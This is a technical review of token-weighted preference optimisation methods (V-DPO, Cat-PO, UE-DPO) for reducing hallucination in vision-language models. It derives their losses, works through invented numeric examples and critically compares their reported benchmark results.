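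### Guidance borrowed from image generators

Xie, Li and colleagues argue in *V-DPO* (2024) that vision-language models hallucinate partly because they rely too heavily on the language model inside them. Their remedy adapts classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans developed in 2022 for diffusion models. With this method, an image generator asked to draw a cat makes one prediction with the request and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. Other researchers later used this method to make language models and image captioners more specific.

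For an image $v$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the guided probability is

$$\hat\pi(y\mid v,x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid v,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)^{g}$$

With $g=1$, this is the model's ordinary prediction. A larger $g$ gives more weight to the image's contribution. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect of $g=2$ on three words from the sofa sentences.

| Word | With image | Without image | Ratio | After guidance |
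|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| two | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.90 |
| three | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

"The" is equally likely without the image, so guidance leaves it alone. The image makes "two" three times as likely, and guidance raises it further. (The example assumes that all other words in the number's place have a combined probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.60 without it.)

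### From the objective to the loss

Guidance normally requires two predictions for every word the model writes. V-DPO tries to build the effect into the model during training. It starts from the objective behind DPO and adds a bonus for answers that the image makes more likely:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid v,x)}\left[r(v,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,x)}+\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid v,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

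To get the text-only probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, the model is run with the image's vectors replaced by zeroes. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. We write $\kappa=\alpha/\beta$ for the strength of the guidance, though the paper's formulas use $1-\kappa$.

If the text-only probabilities stay fixed and $\kappa$ is below one, the best model satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid v,x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid v,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)^{-\kappa}=\frac{1}{Z(v,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,x)\,e^{\,r(v,x,y)/\beta}$$

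The bracket raised to the power $-\kappa$ is the visual guidance factor. With $\kappa=0$ it disappears, leaving DPO's closed form. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(v,x,y)=\beta\,[\rho(y)-\kappa\,G(y)]+\beta\log Z(v,x),\qquad G(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid v,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the usual log-ratio, and $G(y)$ is the answer's visual gain, the amount by which the image raises its log-probability. As in DPO, $Z(v,x)$ cancels between two answers about the same image, which leaves the V-DPO loss:

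$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\kappa\,(G(y_w)-G(y_l))\big]\Big)$$

The minus sign before $\kappa$ makes the model use the image more, although it looks as if it would do the opposite. When the image already favours the chosen answer, the loss subtracts part of the model's margin for that answer, so training keeps increasing the margin for longer. Further algebra recovers the guidance formula. If $\pi^*$ is the target model of plain DPO, the target of V-DPO is a guided version of $\pi^*$ with strength $g=1/(1-\kappa)$. Xie and colleagues used $\kappa=0.25$ with their synthetic data, which gives $g=4/3$.

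Training on the human-corrected data used $\kappa=1$, where this formula has no finite value. The two $\log\pi(y\mid v,x)$ terms then cancel, and nothing in the objective stops the model from putting all its probability on a single answer, so the derivation no longer describes the model that training should produce. A low learning rate and only four passes through the data presumably kept the model close to its starting point.

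The derivation is also approximate at lower values of $\kappa$. The same network makes the predictions with and without the image, so training changes the text-only probabilities too.

### One weight for the whole pair

V-DPO doesn't use visual gain to identify which words in an answer depend on the image, although the gain is a sum over tokens and could in principle show this. Xie and colleagues block gradients through the guidance factor to keep the text-only predictions stable, so the factor acts as a fixed number at each training step. It changes how strongly the preference pair updates the model, but every token in an answer still has the same coefficient.

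For the edited sofa pair, suppose that training has just begun, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the table above gives the probabilities of "two" and "three". The visual gain is $\log 3\approx1.10$ for "two" and $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ for "three". If the other words gain equally in both answers, the difference in visual gain is 1.79. Plain DPO starts with a coefficient of $0.5\times\sigma(0)=0.25$ on every token. With $\kappa=0.25$, V-DPO raises it to

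$$0.5\times\sigma(0.5\times0.25\times1.79)\approx0.278$$

"Two" and "the" both get 0.278, even though only "two" depends on the image. V-DPO therefore weights pairs, giving more weight to those in which the image favours the chosen answer. The change is small for a single word. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, the coefficient rises by about 2% at $\kappa=0.25$ and 9% at $\kappa=1$. Answers that differ in many words can have much larger differences in visual gain.

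Xie and colleagues also tested a version that does act on single tokens. It adjusts the model's scores for all possible next words and converts them back into probabilities, so each position gets its own correction. On AMBER, this version hallucinated slightly less in descriptions than standard V-DPO but did worse on yes/no questions. With human-corrected pairs, its CHAIR score was 5.5, compared with 5.6 for standard V-DPO, and its F1 was 80.4, compared with 81.6.

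### Pairs that change the picture

The synthetic data has two kinds of pairs, both made from edited photographs. One photograph, for example, shows a man and a woman cutting a cake with a kitchen knife. ChatGPT suggests an unexpected replacement for the cake, such as a pile of rocks, and an image generator repaints that part of the photograph. An automatic filter then discards edits that don't match their descriptions, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image.

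In a response-contrast pair, the model is given the edited photograph, where rocks replace the cake, and asked what the couple are cutting. "A pile of rocks" is the chosen answer and "A cake" is the rejected one. An image-contrast pair keeps the answer "A pile of rocks" and changes the photograph, so the edited image is chosen and the original is rejected. Training on the image-contrast pair raises the probability of that answer given the edited image relative to its probability given the original.

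In the paper's response-contrast examples, the chosen answers tend to be the odd ones, such as a flamingo with sprinkles rather than a pink doughnut with sprinkles. A model could therefore reduce the loss by favouring odd answers without using the photograph. An image-contrast pair prevents this shortcut because the same answer appears on both sides, but it may allow another, since a model could learn to associate traces of editing with odd answers.

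Image-contrast pairs also simplify V-DPO. The text-only probability of the answer is the same on both sides, so it cancels. If $D_\theta$ is the trained model's difference in log-probability between the two images and $D_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[(1-\kappa)D_\theta-D_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

The loss no longer includes the comparison with no image. It is DPO on two images, with the trained model's difference multiplied by $1-\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.25$, that difference must be a third larger to give the same loss as without this factor.

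The theory is weaker for these pairs because $Z(v,x)$ depends on the image and no longer cancels. Deng, Zou and colleagues, in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, raise this objection to methods that contrast images and add that crude negative images may encourage shortcuts. Kim and Yoon, in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, also argue that such methods often lack fine-grained visual contrast. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, also contrast two images for the same whole answer, after finding that DPO did about as well on MMHal-Bench without any images in its training data.

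### What the guidance factor added to DPO

Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with V-DPO on each of two datasets: 5,000 synthetic pairs and 5,000 of RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs. In the table, the AMBER Hal and MMHal-Bench columns show hallucination rates in percent, and the HallusionBench column shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly for every image paired with them.

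| Pairs | Loss | AMBER F1 | AMBER Hal | MMHal-Bench | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.7 | 36.4 | 62 | 13.2 |
| Synthetic | DPO | 83.1 | 33.6 | 59 | 22.0 |
| Synthetic | V-DPO | 83.5 | 30.8 | 53 | 22.2 |
| Human-corrected | DPO | 80.9 | 27.3 | 60 | 16.7 |
| Human-corrected | V-DPO | 81.6 | 27.3 | 56 | 17.4 |

The choice of data mattered more than the guidance factor on three of the four tests. Synthetic pairs worked better for AMBER's yes/no questions and for HallusionBench, which includes edited images, while human-corrected pairs worked better for descriptions, perhaps because RLHF-V contains many long descriptions.

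The paper emphasises improvements over the untrained model, which makes V-DPO look stronger than a comparison with DPO does. On HallusionBench, V-DPO gained 9.0 points with synthetic pairs, but DPO gained 8.8 with the same pairs. Visual guidance helped most on MMHal-Bench, where V-DPO's gain over DPO was about six answers out of 96 with synthetic pairs and four with human-corrected ones. With synthetic pairs, visual guidance also reduced hallucinated descriptions by 2.8 points, but the share of real objects mentioned fell from 50.2% to 49.1%.

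On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the factor raised AMBER F1 from 84.9 to 86.3 with synthetic pairs and from 85.0 to 85.9 with human-corrected ones. These gains are larger than those on the older model. But the comparison of guidance strengths used AMBER, one of the tests in the main results, so V-DPO's AMBER scores may be slightly too high.

V-DPO differed most clearly from DPO on image-contrast pairs, where it widened the log-probability gap between matching and mismatched images by 11.01, compared with 9.37 for DPO. On response-contrast pairs, the figures were 19.17 and 18.54. Xie and colleagues conclude that V-DPO is especially good at learning from image contrast. But the formula above predicts a larger gap simply because the scaled loss takes longer to satisfy, and a longer DPO run might produce the same result. They also don't report separate benchmark scores for the two kinds of synthetic pair, so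 it is unclear how much the image pairs contributed.

On response-contrast pairs, the results for reliance on language are ambiguous. The text-only difference between accurate and hallucinated answers grew less under V-DPO (6.35) than under DPO (7.58), which fits the aim of learning less from wording alone. But the difference in visual gain, the quantity the factor uses, also grew slightly less under V-DPO (11.10) than under DPO (11.25).

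Using the untrained model for the text-only predictions improved V-DPO further. With human-corrected pairs, AMBER F1 rose from 81.6 to 82.4, and CHAIR fell from 5.6 to 5.2. Xie and colleagues think this helped because the text-only predictions had become unreliable during training. But if this run also used $\kappa=1$, the trained model's probabilities would cancel out of the margin, and each pair would keep the same weight even as the model learned it. That constant weight may have helped more than the better text-only predictions.

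### Cat-PO and the match between words and image features

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *CAT-PO*, set a separate weight for every token. They calculate three scores from the model itself:

- The global score adds up the token's attention to all patches of the image.
- The local score is high when that attention concentrates on a few patches, and low when it spreads evenly. It is one minus the normalised entropy of the attention.
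- The semantic score measures similarity between the token's vector and the average of the patch vectors, with the patches that get more attention counting more.

After scaling each score to between 0 and 1, Cat-PO combines them, with a constant $a$ setting the balance between attention and similarity:

$$s_t=a\left(\tfrac12\,\text{global}_t+\tfrac12\,\text{local}_t\right)+(1-a)\,\text{semantic}_t$$

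It then smooths the result with $T_t=\tanh(s_t)$, which flattens out at higher scores and is meant to keep the gradients stable. The token weight is

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\lambda+T_t&\text{if the token is in the chosen answer}\\\lambda+1-T_t&\text{if it is in the rejected answer,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a base weight. These weights multiply the token log-ratios $\ell_t$ in the DPO loss. They come from a single calculation before training, which took about two and a quarter hours. Unlike TPO's reward, they count from the first training step.

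A second loss term penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. At each position, it multiplies the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions by the same weight $w_t$.

The two rules for $w_t$ affect edited pairs unexpectedly. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the smoothed scores are 0.7 for "sofa" and 0.1 for "the".

| Word | Weight if chosen | Weight if rejected | Difference |
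|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| the | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

The words "the" and "sofa" both belong to the shared opening "On the sofa sit", whose terms would cancel in plain DPO. Cat-PO pushes "sofa" up and "the" down, although neither is related to the error. If the wrong number, "three", also scores 0.7, its weight in the rejected answer is 0.8, so training pushes "the" down as hard as "three".

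In practice, the damage seems limited. Zheng and colleagues report that 97.6% of the tokens in chosen answers were more likely under Cat-PO than under DPO. The KL term may protect words such as "the" by keeping their probabilities close to the reference model's.

### Cat-PO's results and the role of the KL term

The main experiments used RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its AMBER Hal and MMHal-Bench columns again show hallucination rates. The variants of Cat-PO use only its attention scores or only its similarity score, or leave out the KL term.

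| Training | AMBER F1 | AMBER Hal | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 36.4 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| V-DPO | 81.6 | 27.3 | 56.0 |
| TPO | 85.0 | – | 51.0 |
| Attention only | – | 25.9 | 55.0 |
| Similarity only | – | 27.7 | 47.0 |
| Cat-PO without KL | – | 26.9 | 53.0 |
| Cat-PO | 85.3 | 23.7 | 42.0 |

Cat-PO had the lowest hallucination rates. On MMHal-Bench, it hallucinated in about nine fewer answers than TPO, but TPO was slightly more accurate on AMBER's yes/no questions (79.3% against 78.0%). With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, 22.0% of descriptions contained hallucinations under Cat-PO, compared with 26.3% under DPO. Cat-PO also beat DPO on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and its LLaVA-Bench scores suggest that it didn't reduce general helpfulness.

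The KL term seems to account for much of the improvement. Removing it from Cat-PO raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by eleven points, whereas adding the combined weights to DPO without the KL term lowered the rate by only about five. On AMBER descriptions, the weights without the KL term were almost no better than DPO. Zheng and colleagues didn't test plain DPO with an unweighted KL term, which would show how much of the benefit depends on token weights.

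The DPO baseline's three AMBER description scores are identical to those in *V-DPO*, so they probably come from that earlier experiment. If so, the comparison is also uneven, because that DPO run trained for four passes through the data and Cat-PO trained for six. The table also leaves out AMBER's Cover score, so it is hard to tell whether Cat-PO's descriptions contained fewer errors partly because they mentioned fewer objects.

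FiSAO, the method in *Fine-Grained Verifiers* (2024), measures the match more directly, but only for words that name objects. It would score "lamp" or "dogs" but not "three" or "beside". It compares each object word with the image using the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the picture into vectors. It then sets rewards using thresholds based on the scores of correct and hallucinated objects, and trains the model on these rewards with reinforcement learning instead of a DPO loss.

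### A word can depend on the image and still be wrong

All these methods treat a connection to the image as a useful sign, but incorrect text can also be strongly connected to the image. Suppose the model mistakes the cat on the sofa for a small dog and writes "three dogs". The image might raise the probability of "three" from 0.20 to 0.60, even though the count is wrong. A correct word may also hardly depend on the image. For example, a model can easily predict "green" after "the grass is" without seeing the image.

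The preference labels provide some protection because they decide whether training pushes an answer's probability up or down. The image-based score changes only the strength of the push, but that strength can still be wrong. If the model misreads the sofa picture as above, and the image lowers the probability of "two" from 0.20 to 0.10, the difference in visual gain becomes −1.79. This misreading reduces the pair's weight, as V-DPO's starting coefficient falls to 0.222, below DPO's 0.25.

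Cat-PO has a similar problem within the answer, because its weighting rule suits invented objects better than misread ones. In a rejected answer, an invented lamp may have diffuse attention and match every image patch poorly, which would give it a high weight. But a wrong count such as "three" may come with focused attention on the animals, which would give it a low weight. Positions, numbers and attributes made up about 47% of the errors in the RLHF-V corrections, and many such errors concern objects that are in the picture.

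Some evidence supports using the connection. In *Fine-Grained Verifiers*, hallucinated objects generally had lower scores than correct ones. This is the most direct support for the assumption, but it covers only object words. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* reports that answers became more accurate when the visual evidence relevant to a question, as identified by the model's own attention, was strengthened. Some errors therefore seem to occur when the model attends to the right evidence but gives it too little influence.

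The evidence for raw attention is weaker. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* that methods based only on attention can't reliably separate hallucinated answers from correct ones. In one *CAT-PO* example, attention for the word "horse" mostly missed the horse, but the similarity score compensated. For "train", the similarity score was abnormally low and attention compensated. These cases support combining several signals, but they don't show what happens when the signals agree on a false word, because both words name things that are in the pictures.

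Models can also attend to the wrong part of an image. According to *COPO* (2026), models trained only on whether their final answers are correct can focus too much on the background and learn false associations between backgrounds and answers. For example, a model might say "boat" because it sees water, even if there is no boat. The answer would still depend on the image, and removing the water might change it.

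*V-DPO* reports that, before preference training, the difference in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers had much the same distribution with the image as without it. The image apparently did little to help the model tell them apart, so visual gain may be a poor guide to accuracy at the start of training.

As with TPO, comparing the scores of true and false words would be a better test. RLHF-V's corrections and M-HalDetect's labels already provide the judgements needed for this comparison. Reporting results for invented objects separately from those for wrong numbers, positions and attributes would show whether the methods miss misreadings as often as the sofa example suggests.

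## Directing credit to what the model fails to see

TPO, V-DPO and Cat-PO all use the model itself to estimate how much its words depend on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (CVPR 2026) object that these estimates mostly reveal what the model can already see. Their method, uncertainty-aware exploratory DPO (UE-DPO), gives extra weight to words in the chosen answer that the model fails to support with the image.

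### The case against visual sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model still in training does not perceive images reliably. If noise in the image lowers a word's score, the model must already be using the relevant part of the image, so giving that word more weight reinforces what the model has already learned. A small or unclear detail hardly affects the scores, so it gets little weight, however important it is. They call this problem self-referential bias.

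One of their examples is a photograph with people standing far in the background. The chosen answer correctly mentions "other people", but adding noise to the image barely changes the scores for these words, because the model made little use of the distant figures even in the clear image. A method that weights words by their sensitivity to noise would give the phrase little weight.

The claim about reliability is hard to dispute. But a word can depend strongly on the image and still be wrong, as with the miscounted dogs, so the model may still have something to learn about it. Zhang and colleagues direct their criticism at TPO and V-DPO, but neither method gives the strongest training signal to the words most sensitive to the image. The criticism applies better to Cat-PO, which favours chosen words with a strong link to the image.

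Other researchers have found sensitivity useful. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) used GPT-5 to mark, in answers to visual maths problems, the words that nobody could infer without the figure. These words depended on the image more than the others. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that only a few tokens depend strongly on the image and argues that giving all tokens equal credit dilutes the reward. Both findings are compatible with blind spots, since words that need the image can have high sensitivity on average even if those describing the faintest details have almost none.

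There is also evidence that sensitivity is a noisy signal. *PRPO* (2026) reports that many tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that depended strongly on the image were just as sensitive to unstable pixel-level features. It therefore favours tokens with high dependence and low instability. In *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on only the most visually sensitive tokens worked less well than training on all tokens. Discarding the other tokens is much cruder than reweighting them, but the result suggests that sensitivity misses tokens that matter.

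### How UE-DPO measures uncertainty

A blind spot and an ordinary word such as "the" can both have low visual sensitivity. To separate them, UE-DPO makes a noisy copy of the image, as TPO does, and finds the token $\hat y_t$ that the model would most likely write next if it saw only that copy. It then compares this guess with the token $y_t$ in the training answer, using the model's logits for the clear image $v$. The difference is the token uncertainty:

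$$u_t=\text{logit}(\hat y_t\mid x,v,y_{<t})-\text{logit}(y_t\mid x,v,y_{<t})$$

The table shows invented logits for three words in "On the sofa sit two dogs and a cat". Suppose the cat is in shadow and the model can barely detect it.

| Word in answer | Guess from noisy image | Logit of guess | Logit of word | $u_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| dogs | people | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| cat | cushion | 5 | 3 | 2 |

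With the clear image, "dogs" scores higher than the guess "people", so its uncertainty $u_t$ is negative. The guess "cushion" still scores higher than "cat", so the uncertainty for "cat" is positive. Both logits in $u_t$ come from the same prediction, so a shift common to both doesn't change $u_t$, though it can inflate TPO's measure of visual sensitivity.

The formula can give a high uncertainty when the model has missed nothing in the image. If the model's most likely word is the same with both images, $u_t$ is the gap between that word and the word in the answer. That gap could equally reflect an object the model missed or an unusual choice of words. If the model expects "sofa" and the chosen answer has "settee", the uncertainty is high even though the model recognised the sofa.

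The measure can also miss an error that the model makes only with the clear image. Suppose the model guesses "two" from the noisy image, then mistakes the cat for a dog in the clear one and switches to "three". The correct word, "two", is the same as the guess, so its uncertainty is zero. UE-DPO is therefore better suited to mistakes that come from language habits than to mistakes that come from misreading objects.

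### Different weights for chosen and rejected answers

In the chosen answer, UE-DPO selects the 40% of tokens with the lowest visual sensitivity and gives them extra weight. In the rejected answer, it selects the 40% with the highest sensitivity and reduces their weight, to protect details that the model read correctly. All other tokens keep a weight of one. For the selected tokens, the weights are

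$$\lambda_t^w=1+\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_t-\mu}{\varsigma}\right),\qquad \lambda_t^l=1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_t-\mu}{\varsigma}\right)$$

Here $\varsigma$ is the standard deviation of the selected tokens' uncertainties, and $\mu$ is the "first quantile" of those uncertainties, by which Zhang and colleagues presumably mean the first quartile. With $\alpha=0.3$, the value used for LLaVA-1.5-7B, weights can approach 1.3 in the chosen answer and 0.7 in the rejected one.

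Suppose the four least sensitive words in the sofa sentence are "the", "and", "a" and "cat", with uncertainties of 0, 0, 0 and 2. The first quartile is then 0 and the standard deviation is 1. "Cat" gets a weight of $1+0.3\times\sigma(2)\approx1.26$, but the other three get 1.15 each, because $\sigma(0)$ is one half. Their extra weight totals 0.45, compared with 0.26 for "cat".

This does limited harm because a token's effect on the logits shrinks as its probability approaches one, so extra weight on an easily predicted "the" changes little. For the same reason, plain DPO already has a larger effect on the logits of unlikely words. But UE-DPO's formula distinguishes only weakly between a blind spot and a function word. If $\mu$ is the first quartile, at least three-quarters of the selected tokens in a chosen answer get a weight of 1.15 or more.

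The weights also affect the text that an edited pair shares. "The" may have a weight of 1.15 in the chosen answer and 1 in the rejected one, while "sofa" may have weights of 1 and 0.85. Each word's contributions from the two answers then no longer cancel, and training raises the probability of both words. Cat-PO, by contrast, can lower the probability of a shared "the". Raising the probability of shared text is mostly harmless if the text is true, and it may counteract DPO's tendency to make chosen answers less likely. Some of the training signal therefore resembles ordinary fine-tuning on the shared words.

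### The weight as an exponent

Instead of multiplying the log-ratio $\ell_t$ by the token weight, UE-DPO uses the weight as an exponent on the trained model's probability and leaves the reference model's probability alone. Inside the logarithm, the exponent becomes a multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t\big(\lambda_t^w\log\pi_\theta(y_t^w)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w)\big)-\sum_t\big(\lambda_t^l\log\pi_\theta(y_t^l)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

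Each probability is conditional on the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. UE-DPO blocks gradients through the weights, so training can't reduce the loss just by changing the uncertainty estimates. A token with a weight of 1.26 has a gradient 26% larger than it would have without weighting.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the exponent as a change in regularisation, the part of the objective that limits how far the model moves from the reference. For each token, it multiplies $\log\pi$ by $\lambda$ in the penalty while leaving $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged. Let $Q^*$ be the value of choosing a token, counting both its immediate reward and what can follow. The best model then satisfies

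$$\log\pi^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\frac{Q^*+\eta}{\beta}\right]-1$$

where $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the influence of a low reference probability. With $\lambda=1.3$, for example, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\lambda}$ turns 1% into about 2.9%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this frees the model to write correct words that the reference model overlooked.

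But $\lambda$ also divides the contribution from the reward. As $\lambda$ grows, the whole bracket has less effect and $\log\pi^*$ moves towards −1, a probability of about 37%. A larger weight therefore raises the target probability of a word that even the best model would rarely choose, but lowers it for a word that should have a high probability, such as 80%, as is the case for many clear visual facts. If UE-DPO corrects such words, the likely reason is the larger gradient during a short training run, not the theoretical optimum.

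The theory also assumes that each token has one weight in a given context. In an edited pair, "sofa" follows the same words in both answers but can have a different weight in each, so no single objective of this kind matches the loss exactly.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, had already used a loss of the same form, with a single multiplier for all tokens, to control entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. A multiplier of 1.1 raised entropy from 1.32 to 1.48, and 0.9 lowered it to 1.11. They also point out that the altered penalty isn't zero when the trained and reference models are identical, which matters in practice for UE-DPO at the start of training.

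### Stronger training on the whole pair

Unlike plain DPO, UE-DPO doesn't start with a margin of zero. Suppose each answer has ten weighted tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, and the weights are 1.15 in the chosen answer and 0.85 in the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the starting margin is

$$0.1\times\big[10\times0.15\times(-3)-10\times(-0.15)\times(-3)\big]=-0.9$$

The common factor in the gradient rises from $\sigma(0)=0.5$ to $\sigma(0.9)\approx0.711$, an increase of 42%. It applies to every token in the pair, including those with a weight of one. (These figures are a calculation from the loss and don't appear in the paper.)

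The increase even reverses the intended protection for the rejected answer. A token with a weight of 0.85 gets $0.85\times1.42\approx1.21$ times its push in plain DPO, so its penalty rises by 21%. It is protected only relative to other tokens in the same answer. A token in the chosen answer with a weight of 1.15 gets about 1.64 times its push in plain DPO.

A log-probability of −3 means a probability of about 5%, which is low for ordinary words, but real answers have more than ten weighted tokens. If 40% of the tokens in a 64-token answer are weighted, that makes about 26. With the same weights and an average log-probability of −1, the starting margin would be −0.78, and the gradient would still rise by about 37%.

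Part of UE-DPO's benefit may therefore come from stronger training overall. The effect could be smaller than one would expect from the 42% figure if training used Adam, a common optimiser that largely compensates for a uniform change in gradient size. But a lower starting margin also keeps the gradient large for longer, because the log-ratios have to grow further before the loss levels off. A useful control would give plain DPO the same starting margin. Another would assign UE-DPO's weights to randomly chosen tokens, to test whether their placement matters.

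### Results over the untrained models

The table gives hallucination rates in percent before and after UE-DPO training on 5,700 RLHF-V pairs. For Object HalBench, it shows the response-level rate.

| Model | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7 → 13.7 | 61 → 48 | 34.7 → 17.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.0 → 13.7 | 52 → 45 | 31.8 → 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.2 → 16.7 | 49 → 41 | 44.4 → 14.7 |

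The reductions are much larger for descriptions than for MMHal-Bench, where they amount to about twelve, seven and eight answers out of 96. With 16,000 AI-labelled pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset, the 7B model did better still, at 11.6% on Object HalBench, 37% on MMHal-Bench and 12.5% on AMBER.

These comparisons combine the effects of the weights and preference training. Zhang and colleagues' DPO run on the RLHF-V pairs had already reduced the 7B model's AMBER rate to 22.9%, but *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.5% for plain DPO on RLHF-V data. The difference between these two DPO results is about twice the further reduction from UE-DPO, so the training setup can matter more than the weights.

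The results don't depend heavily on $\alpha$. At five values from 0.20 to 0.40, the 7B model's AMBER rate stayed between 17.4% and 19.2%, and its MMHal-Bench rate stayed between 48% and 51%. Both were lowest at 0.30, but neither changed steadily as $\alpha$ increased. In the ten-token example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.40 would double the starting offset from −0.6 to −1.2. The lack of a trend suggests that more pressure isn't always better, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having some extra pressure.

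Changing the share of selected tokens had a similar effect. The AMBER rate was 18.8% with 30% of tokens selected, 17.4% with 40% and 18.2% with 50%. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 53%, 48% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues chose both settings on tests that also appear in their main results, which probably inflates those results slightly. They used a smaller $\alpha$ for the other two models (0.25 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 0.15 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and suggest that more capable models need less extra pressure, though three models are too few to establish this.

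### Self-assessment and noisy labels

UE-DPO still has the problem of self-assessment, because the model in training supplies the guess from the noisy image, both logits in the uncertainty formula, and the sensitivity scores that select the tokens. However, the method compares the model's choice with the training answer, which comes from outside the model. This is an advantage when people have checked the chosen answers, but it makes the method dependent on the accuracy of those answers.

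The evidence for bias in earlier methods is also thin. In heat maps from Zhang and colleagues, some words, including "other people", have low sensitivity and high uncertainty. This shows that the two signals can disagree, but not whether TPO or V-DPO learns small details more slowly than large ones. Testing that would require tracking both kinds of detail during training.

*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measurement for whole pairs. Qiu and colleagues held out 10% of a preference dataset, divided it into four groups by difficulty and tracked the rewards while training LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO. The hardest pairs had consistently lower rewards than the easiest across three training runs. Some of this difference is expected, because a pair counted as hard if its answers were difficult to tell apart, but the result still supports the idea that ordinary DPO concentrates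 on easy distinctions. They estimated difficulty with CLIP and a generative vision-language model, both already trained, so the estimates did not depend on the changing outputs of the model in training.

Mistakes in chosen answers pose a more practical risk. If an annotator overlooked a mention of a lamp that isn't in the image, adding noise to the image may hardly change the score for "lamp", and the model may correctly give another word a higher probability. The token "lamp" then has low sensitivity and high uncertainty, just like a token for a real object that the model failed to detect, so UE-DPO gives it extra weight.

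This problem can be serious in image classification. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning* (2021) added 10% label noise to three datasets. The examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones, and training on them did far worse than training on a random selection. In *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) also found that favouring high-loss examples worked less well with noisy data. They conclude that a measure of difficulty has to distinguish noise from examples that are hard for other reasons.

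UE-DPO is less exposed to this risk because it keeps every token and never raises a weight above $1+\alpha$. Human correction should also leave fewer errors in the RLHF-V answers. UE-DPO's smaller advantage over DPO on the AI-labelled data is consistent with a noise problem, but DPO had less room to improve there. Adding known errors to some of the chosen answers would test the risk directly.

*ConfPO* (2025) takes a similar approach in text-only models and would face the same problem. It trains only on tokens whose probability is no higher than the average for their answer, on the theory that these carry more information about preferences. *PEAR* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for vision-language models, combines token probability with visual dependence. It starts with visual dependence, then gives extra credit to low-probability tokens, adjusted by how much each depends on the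 image.

### Details the model cannot see

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's limited perception of tiny objects may restrict what UE-DPO can achieve. If the image's vectors contain no usable information about the distant people, training can't teach the model to recognise them. But it can still make the model more likely to mention "other people" in scenes that usually contain a crowd, which would cause new hallucinations.

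Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that a model trained on details it cannot perceive learns "to guess rather than to see". They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. Its score on POPE's questions about objects fell below its original level and kept falling as they added data, and it made more object errors in AMBER descriptions. RLHF-V's experiment with GPT-4V descriptions had a similar result.

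*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach to UE-DPO by removing difficult details from the training captions. Its method, KnowAda, turns each caption into questions and asks the model to answer each one several times. It then edits out facts that the model often gets wrong, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". Training LLaVA-7B on edited human captions instead of the originals reduced the share of its statements that people judged false from 33.4% to 17.1%. But the share of reference facts it covered also fell, from 48.1% to 31.8%, and its descriptions were about half as long.

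Both studies used ordinary fine-tuning, which has no rejected answer to discourage a wrong guess. Preference pairs might do better, particularly if the rejected answer contains the guess the model would otherwise make. KnowAda's result also shows the drawback of avoiding every detail that is difficult for the model, since the model may be able to get some of them right.

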